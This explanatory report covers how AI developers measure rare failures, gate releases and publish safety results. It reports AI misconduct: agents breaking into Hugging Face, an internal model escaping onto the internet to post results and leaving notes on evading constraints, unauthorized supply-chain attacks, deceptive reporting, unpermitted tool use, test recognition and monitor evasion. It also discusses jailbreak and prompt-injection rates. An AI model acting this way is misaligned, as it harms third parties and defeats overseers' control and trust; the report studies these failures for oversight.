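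The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble those in the test, so they don't cover attackers who change their methods. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that the method tends to predict too many failures, which is the safer error. That protection weakens when the test misses a rare kind of request on which the model often fails, because the forecast is based only on the test data.

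*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates from a small test to larger numbers of tries. It assumes that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded after N tries falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is estimated from the small test. If α is 0.5, making 100 times as many tries cuts that share to a tenth. The forecast will be too high if some requests never succeed. For the imaginary model with 100 vulnerable requests out of 500, the true success rate levels off at 20%, but the forecast would keep rising towards 100%.

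### Making rare failures common enough to measure

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Among 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

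To avoid collecting so many responses, the team used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sampled from this altered version, and gave each harmful response a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimated rate of harmful responses for the original model is the average of these weights over all the responses, with harmless ones counted as zero. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful response was 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated rate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

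Their estimates also show that a developer who precisely measures the risk from one wording of a request may still know little about the risk from another. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For one hateful request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19%. The lower figure is uncertain because the team directly checked only 10,000 responses per request, too few to confirm a rate that small.

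Importance sampling fails when the altered model rarely produces the kinds of failure that matter in the model being tested. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a different approach on models trained to write more secure code. They reversed the change that training had made to each model's word probabilities, and continued past the model as it was before that training until insecure code became common. They then measured the failure rate there and how quickly it was changing, and extrapolated back to the trained model. Pernice and Aranguri had already used a related method on the small model Qwen 3 4B in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

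Reichherzer and colleagues used about 1,000 labeled responses per measurement, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. Their method estimated rates as low as a few in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of responses to measure by direct counting. One of the other four estimates was about eight times too low, an error that could let an unsafe model pass a release gate. For another target, importance sampling gave an estimate more than 60 times too low, while the new method's estimate was 31% too high. The method depends on the trend staying steady between the altered model and the real one. All the tests used versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, on short coding tasks, so they don't establish that the method works for jailbreaks.

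Estimates for still rarer events are harder to verify. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a rate of one in a billion to within about 10% by direct sampling would take roughly 100 billion responses. They avoided this by studying events whose probability they could calculate another way, mostly the appearance of a chosen word or word fragment in the output. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then applies importance sampling. For events rarer than one in ten million, it used computing power over 800 times as efficiently as direct sampling. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of repeated estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a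 model is just above or just below a limit.

These methods need access to the model's internal probabilities, and most also need a second version of the model that has been altered or is less safe. Developers have both, but outsiders who can only send messages to a product usually have neither. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second version. It periodically shifts sampling effort towards unfinished responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event, but it still needs the model's internal signals to find them.

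A developer choosing among these methods should care more about underestimates than overestimates, because an underestimate can let an unsafe model through. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for comparing estimators that lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. The score also gives a usable result when an estimator returns exactly zero, as direct sampling often does for rare failures.

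If a model fails once in 100,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, direct sampling produces about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Altering the model to fail more often also lowers that ratio. In one example from Reichherzer and colleagues, the altered model produced 124 failures in 1,024 responses, few enough for a person to read every one.

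## What happens when a model fails

Suppose the assistant gives harmful help on 20 of its 500 requests (4%) one night, and the gate blocks its release. The developer can fix the model and test it again, add a filter outside the model, restrict who may use it, release it anyway and record who accepted the risk, or withhold it. These options depend on different claims about what will happen next, so they need different evidence.

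### Fixing the model and testing it again

After a fix, engineers naturally rerun the attacks that worked. The result will usually overstate the improvement, even if nobody trained the model on those attacks, because they worked partly by chance. Suppose a test has 500 attacks, of which 200 each succeed 10% of the time and the other 300 never do. One run will find about 20 that work. If engineers rerun those 20 without changing the model, they should expect only two to work again, which looks like a 90% improvement. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

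Training on the 20 requests distorts the comparison further, so a fair test would use new attacks of the same kind on both the old and new versions. If the old version fails on 4% of them and the new one on 1%, the fix has probably worked. If both fail on 1%, the new attacks are just easier to resist. The developer also needs to rerun the harmless requests, in case the fix mostly makes the model refuse more.

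Even new attacks of the same kind don't test how a repaired model handles an attacker who changes method. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes using fixed tests to track known problems from one model to the next. A developer who reruns only such tests after a repair is checking only for known problems. To look for unknown ones, OpenAI runs "auditor agents", which alter a task or its surroundings, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI confirms the finding and builds a new fixed test, which it uses to compare models and try out fixes.

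OpenAI had to adjust which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse before it released them on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying it made the change after seeing the models' resistance to jailbreaks decline. He judges that this only partly solved the problem. A partial fix may be enough for release, but the useful evidence would be the failure rate on attacks that weren't used to make the adjustment.

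### Filters, limits on access and accepted risk

A developer can often add a filter faster than it can retrain a model. But the filter may catch a smaller share of harmful answers during an attack than in a general test, because a disguised request that fools the model may also fool the filter. Suppose an assistant fails 4% of the time. If the filter catches 80% of the harmful answers, as it did in a general test, the rate falls to 0.8%. If it catches only half of them during an attack, the rate is 2%. Testers therefore need to attack the model and filter together. They also need to count the harmless conversations the filter stops, because wrongly blocking 1% of ten million conversations a day would interrupt 100,000 of them.

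To deal with an agent that deletes files without permission, the developer needs a monitor that watches what the agent does and can stop it. A filter that reads answers can't do much about this kind of failure. The evidence should show how many unauthorized actions the monitor catches and how much the agent can do before the monitor intervenes.

Restricting access makes sense when an ability is valuable to some users and dangerous in the hands of others. The developer should show that it can verify approved users and notice when they share or sell their accounts. It also has to test whether a jailbreak can unlock the restricted help in the version everyone else gets. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer reduced cybersecurity refusals at launch only to a small, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. According to the passages thezvi quotes, approval covers a particular field and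 use, and monitoring continues afterwards.

If the developer releases the model despite the failure, someone with the authority to do so should accept the risk in writing. The record should estimate the number of harmful answers, since a percentage alone doesn't show the scale of the risk. If 10,000 people a day each ask the assistant for harmful help once, and the test represents their requests well, a 4% failure rate means about 400 harmful answers a day. The record should also give the reasons for accepting the risk and the evidence that would lead the developer to withdraw the model. The acceptance should have an expiry date so that one exception doesn't become the new limit.

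Withholding a model requires the least evidence, because doubt about its safety can be reason enough. The developer should still write down what result would allow a release. Otherwise it could later release a similar model under a new version number, and nobody could tell whether the original problem was gone.

### Harm before release

A model withheld from release can still do damage, because testers have to run it and the developer's own staff may already be using it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, a break-in that no gate at public release could have prevented.

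Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another case at OpenAI. The company told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model and later returned it to internal use with better safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this kind of harm to a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't aboard.

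Testing can create risk. To measure what a model can do, researchers often use a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual refusals. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who stole that version, would have fewer safeguards to defeat than a member of the public. Developers also use unreleased models to write code for later ones, and a model that altered an experiment's results could mislead the people deciding whether its successor is safe. Transformer argues that this concern is more than theoretical, citing a Reuters report that a model in internal use at OpenAI left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Corrupted research is one of the threats OpenAI considered for GPT-6.2 Astra.

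The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reached a similar view of the timing. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer therefore needs gates before training continues, before employees use a model, and before the public gets it.

### OpenAI's reviews at three stages

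OpenAI set out such a system on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards to judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring, while OpenAI gathers evidence about the model's conduct |
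| Internal use | Employees use it for practical work, with wider access to the internet and company systems | The model's own conduct, controls on the system around it, and real-time monitoring |
| Public release | People and organizations outside the company use it | The model's own conduct and controls on the system around it, with monitoring in most settings |

OpenAI is less sure during training that a model will behave as intended, so it isolates the model inside virtual machines (simulated computers) and cuts the whole group of machines off from the internet. It red-teams this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to get out, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be separated from.

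OpenAI also assesses what it calls monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If monitorability declines, a clean monitoring record becomes weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarizes the later stages. Once a model enters internal use, employees can give it access to code, internal infrastructure and the company's Slack messages. OpenAI then concentrates on preventing it from bypassing security limits, leaking data or sending sensitive information to unauthorized destinations. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. This can cut a runaway task short only after someone or something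 notices the problem.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the group consists of leaders from across OpenAI, so its members work for the company whose models they review. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above management, may oversee the determinations.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that formal safety arguments should begin before a model leaves research. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for desired results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those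 in aviation or nuclear power.

Eight days earlier, on September 20, a model in training had used a faulty network setting to get around its isolation and gain limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company could still stop the work at this stage, before the model moved to the next one.

### GPT-4o in 2025

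The tests can be at fault when a bad version passes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon found that it flattered them and agreed too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI wrote the following month that its automated tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had liked the new version, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, so no score supported the testers' concern. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable results and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to let concerns about behavior block future launches even when it could not measure them precisely.

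No test existed for the problem with the GPT-4o update, so no one had to waive a failed result to release it. The update would have passed a gate based only on scores. The case supports giving human testers the power to hold a release while someone investigates a vague concern, although that power will also cause some needless delays.

### GPT-6 Astra's release

OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and restricted access to it. The company announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, then paused Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent organizations test the model's cyber abilities before deployment. OpenAI released the model with restricted cyber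 features on September 3, two days after classifying it as Critical.

AISI later reported that Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulated security exercises. The newspaper Eastern Eye describes these as supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers. It sometimes continued even after the instructions ruled out anything not listed, and it occasionally acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope.

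The 29.2% figure describes how Astra behaved while working on an assigned task. It is not an attack success rate, because nobody was trying to trick the model into harmful behavior. AISI ran the exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and nothing outside the simulation was harmed. AISI also cautioned that Astra may have recognized the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often the released product would attack an outside system.

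The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative because the rate rose almost fivefold, which suggests that Astra's release depended more on the surrounding safeguards than its predecessor's did. Restricting cyber features reduces the number of people who can deliberately use Astra for an attack, but it does less to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while working for an approved user. For example, an agent working for a security professional with permission to test one company could still attack another.

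OpenAI had consulted AISI before the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, includes sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and on tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI. The company therefore had at least some outside evidence about the model's conduct when it decided to release it. AISI's results with the safeguards off cannot establish whether that decision was right. The strongest argument for release would be evidence from the same exercises, repeated with the safeguards on, that the safeguards stopped the attacks without stopping legitimate security work.

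### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Associated Press (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Jain, the model fell short at staying within its scope and authorization and at telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Rai also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive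 behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking permission.

These accounts identify the kinds of failure but give no scores, number of tests or pass mark. Readers can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra misled testers in 2% of tasks or 40%, or how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra. They also can't tell whether the model failed to meet a threshold set in advance or whether reviewers weighed all the evidence and decided the model wasn't good enough. Jain's remark that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" suggests judgment played a part.

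OpenAI could probably have published a comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The system card for GPT-6 Astra covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, including when it writes code or has a broken search tool. A score for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would have shown how large a decline OpenAI considered unacceptable.

OpenAI planned to investigate the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior. It would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. This is a reasonable way to fix a model whose abilities are still useful. But if the training rewards good conduct mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only when it recognizes a test. OpenAI would need to check the repaired model in unfamiliar settings and in monitored everyday work.

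GPT-6.2 Astra came nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". In the passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that its new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with an acknowledged weakness similar to the one that had helped stop GPT-6.1.

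The new weakness may be much milder. Without a score for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much the repair helped or how far the model had to improve to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Its similar alignment scores are therefore somewhat weaker evidence of good behavior than GPT-6 Astra's.

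### Marking their own tests

Critics argue that developers set their own tests, grade them and can waive the results. OpenAI's formal rules support much of this charge, since its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is also rewriting its framework while its models approach or cross the thresholds in it. OpenAI describes the changes as stricter, and a framework written largely in 2023 does need updating, but a threshold constrains a developer less if the developer can change it when a model reaches it.

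When a release rule relies on reviewers' overall judgment, they can approve a model with a weak test result without a formal waiver. Suppose a model fails 4% of the time. If the rule requires a failure rate below 3%, someone has to admit making an exception to release it. But if the rule requires only that reviewers consider the risk low enough, they can accept the same result and record a pass. OpenAI disclosed a weakness in how GPT-6.2 Astra reports obstacles but gave no limit to judge it against, so the public record is consistent with either a pass or an exception.

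California has sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the number of incidents doesn't by itself show that managers overrode a release gate.

Some of OpenAI's gates, however, have stopped significant work. The company gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In August it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned frontier run on hold. It also withdrew the internal model that had posted its results on GitHub, although no law required it to. OpenAI disclosed that withdrawal the day before it announced its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in, so the withdrawal was not simply a response to the outcry that followed the announcement.

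Anthropic has also described postponing a stage of initial training to strengthen safety, according to an Axios report relayed by Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees of both companies told Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public, but neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

These decisions are good evidence that developers' gates are not only for show, but much weaker evidence that the limits are in the right place. The public sees every model a developer releases and some of those it withholds, but seldom learns which released models missed an internal target. A company might withhold its worst model while releasing several that narrowly failed. The GPT-6.1 announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of heavy pressure on the industry, so it doesn't show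 what the company would do when fewer people are watching.

Outside assessors could help settle this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training, which is the task most relevant to a release gate. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

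The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

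The publication terms are more encouraging. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its report. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

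The law puts little pressure on developers to improve their tests. Transformer explains that California's law and New York's forthcoming one require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for those practices. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan was any good.

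## What published scores show and leave out

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test records, so most have to judge a release from its system card. The hypothetical assistant's developer could truthfully report only that 98% of attacks in its nightly test failed, leaving out nearly everything a reader needs to interpret that figure.

### How an average hides a failure

The assistant gave harmful help on 10 of its 500 requests, an overall attack success rate of 2%. The requests come from ten categories of 50. If one failure falls in each category, every category also has a rate of 2%. If all ten fall in the fraud category, its rate is 20% and every other category's is zero, so a fraudster who tries five requests should expect one to work.

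Category scores would expose the problem, but readers also need the counts behind them, because scores for small categories vary a lot by chance. If the true failure rate were 2% in every category, at least one category would still show four or more failures out of 50, a rate of 8% or higher, on about one night in six. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the fraud category's ten failures out of 50. The 95% interval for that category runs from about 10% to 34%, well above the 3% limit.

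The average also depends on how many requests each category contributes. The assistant's test includes the same number from every category, but real users don't send harmful requests in equal proportions. The same weakness produces a failure rate of 8% in use if fraud makes up 40% of those requests, and 0.2% if it makes up 1%.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports OpenAI's tests of whether the model caused unintended harm in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales programs. These were tests of conduct, because the danger came mainly from ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra produced a misaligned outcome 3.4% of the time overall, but the rate was 6.8% for unauthorized transactions and zero for destructive actions. OpenAI published the rates for all seven categories, so a company that wants Astra to handle purchases can see that the average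 understates its risk by half.

### What the latest cards report

Astra's card also describes several tests with attackers, some in more detail than others. One came from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools.

| | Known jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks over several messages | Gray Swan's prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set size | Not in the description | Not in the description | 1,810 attacks |
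| Attempt budget | Not stated | Results for a range of budgets | 1, 10 and 15 tries |
| Subjects or settings | Biology, violence and cybersecurity | Not specified | Coding, computer use and tool use |
| Production safeguards | Off | Off | On, in a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" |
| Judge's accuracy | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pass mark | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

In Gray Swan's test, attacks on Astra had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each percentage is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, averaged across the harmful behaviors the attacks aimed for, so multiplying 8.5% by 1,810 doesn't give the number of attacks that worked.

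For the known jailbreaks, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals, which partly make up for a missing sample size. If a rate is r and the interval extends a distance w on either side, the number of independent prompts is roughly

n ≈ 1.96² × r(1 − r) / w²

A refusal rate of 98%, give or take 1.2 percentage points, would imply a test of about 520 prompts.

Half of those jailbreaks came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes the result better evidence about unfamiliar attacks. But some of Astra's lead over older models comes from the choice of test. OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, and the card warns that their scores do not represent real use.

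OpenAI reports many of these results as the share of attacks the model resisted. On its own test of indirect prompt injection, that share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. The share of attacks that succeeded fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Both versions are accurate, but the improvement looks much smaller when reported as a rise of 3.56 percentage points.

The card covers more ground than one OpenAI published in April. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's prompt-injection results for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models score near the top. The decision makes sense, but it means readers can't track one measure from card to card.

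Anthropic gives many of its headline results as comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in the executive summary that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. The summary also reports changes by subject, which an overall average could have hidden. In conversations of several messages, Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

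The figures for Opus 5 limit what a comparison with it can show. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the model's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios are vulnerable to the same attacks.

The Decoder also reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, which seems to make it about four times as resistant as Astra. That comparison holds only if both companies faced the same attacks, used comparable safeguards and averaged the results in the same way. The shared test name and number of attempts give it some support, but a benchmark that draws on successive rounds of attacks can change between two cards.

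Anthropic has published unusually detailed information about how many attempts attackers get in its tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, as VentureBeat reported in February 2026. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the lower figure suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

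Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model card states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Readers can learn from this that Google had thresholds, which a list of scores wouldn't show, but not what the thresholds were or how narrowly the model passed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much more, with sections on independent testing, drawing out the model's full abilities, and whether the model recognizes tests or deliberately underperforms.

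Even a long report can leave readers unable to interpret the results. thezvi complains that he could not work out what many of the scores meant. He also objects that Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. He is one critic, but any reader can check for such switching by noting which older model appears in each comparison.

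### The missing counts

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one outcome measure reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly results from related prompts were correlated, so readers couldn't correct for tests that repeat much the same request.

Exact counts may still leave out the rate a reader needs. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses to each, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the total was between 4 (one per prompt) and 20 (all five per prompt), so the rate per response can only be narrowed to between 0.24% and 1.2%.

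To prevent such gaps, Kaur proposes a reporting template that a developer fills in separately for each harm category. She designed it for tests in which no attack works, but most of its fields suit any result. The table shows the main fields filled in for the assistant's fraud category, assuming all ten failures fell there.

| What to report | The assistant's fraud test |
|---|---|
| The harm and the threat | Help with fraud, given to a user with no special access |
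| The procedure and what counts as one trial | A fixed list, with each request as one trial |
| Trials and harmful results | 50 and 10 |
| Responses per prompt, and correlation between related prompts | One response each; correlation not measured |
| Confidence bounds, with and without an adjustment for related prompts | 10% to 34% without the adjustment |
| The smallest change the test was meant to detect, and its chance of doing so | To be set before the test |
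| The strength of evidence required, with the assumed costs and starting odds | Not set; the gate has only a 3% limit |
| How often the procedure succeeds against models known to be unsafe or acceptable | Not measured |
| Similarity to real use, and results for reworded and new attacks | Not measured |
| The claim that the result supports | The failure rate for similar fraud requests is well above 3% |

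A reader of this table would learn from the numbers that the fraud safeguards need work, and from the blank entries, which matter as much, that nobody has tested those safeguards against rewording.

Completing Kaur's template requires more new measurement than she writes. The counts require little, but the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models require control models and repeated attacks. Her template also has no separate fields for the judge's accuracy or for the exact version and safeguards tested. Developers should add these fields, because an error in any of this information can reverse a release decision.

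Running more trials can't make test prompts more like real use, so similarity to real use has its own field. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people had sent to chatbots. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real questions. She cautions that the questions came from ordinary users, so the gap doesn't show how far the test prompts are from real attacks. There is no large public collection of real attacks to use for that comparison.

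### Results with and without safeguards

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argues that developers should publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. Readers need the post-mitigation results to judge whether the safeguards work, and the pre-mitigation results to judge how much harm would follow if someone defeated the safeguards, retrained the model to ignore them, or stole a copy that lacked them.

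Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrate the argument in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* by testing four models from 2024. They measured each model's knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry with multiple-choice questions mild enough that the model wouldn't refuse to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might realistically make, and counted how often the model complied.

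| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge and compliance scores to see that GPT-4o needed better safeguards and that OpenAI had to protect o1 against theft and retraining. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if readers see only the knowledge scores. With only the compliance scores, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though an attacker who defeated o1's safeguards would gain access to much more chemistry knowledge.

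The exercise demonstrates a way of reading results and was not meant as a formal assessment. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions in place of a real pre-mitigation test. They also chose their cutoffs, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, only as illustrations.

A review of company practice found that OpenAI had published results for o1 from both before and after mitigations. Anthropic had published capability results from "low-refusal" versions of its models but no post-mitigation results, while Google's card for Gemini 1.5 had only post-mitigation results. Disclosure has improved since then. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A reader who saw only the higher figure would think the product unfit for use, while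 the lower figure alone wouldn't show how much it depended on its outer protections.

The benefit of safeguards also varies by setting. In the graphical interface where Opus 4.6 faced 200 attempts, safeguards reduced the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. A developer who published only the 78.6% figure and noted that extra protections existed would have encouraged readers to expect far too much from them.

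A comparison between models can also change with the test setup. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for a user's approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused misaligned outcomes in 18.8% of OpenAI's workplace tests, and Astra, the new model, did so in 3.4%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra still did better, but the gap fell from 15.4 percentage points to 5.

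"Without safeguards" can also mean different things in different tests. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI switched off the production filters but left the model's refusal training in place. For a test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. The first kind of test measures one layer of protection, so a low jailbreak rate would not show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The second kind measures what a model can do with most of its protection removed.

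### When the tested version is not the released one

In December 2024, OpenAI released the full version of its reasoning model o1, and critics objected that the system card did not properly describe the released model. OpenAI had run many of the tests on earlier versions. The card warned that results for the production model might vary slightly, but readers could not check how large the difference was.

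Differences between the tested and released versions of a model matter more for some tests than others. Late training seldom adds much scientific knowledge, so a capability result from a nearly finished version may still be a good guide. Attack results are less likely to carry over, because one change to a filter or to the model's refusals can enable or block a whole class of jailbreaks.

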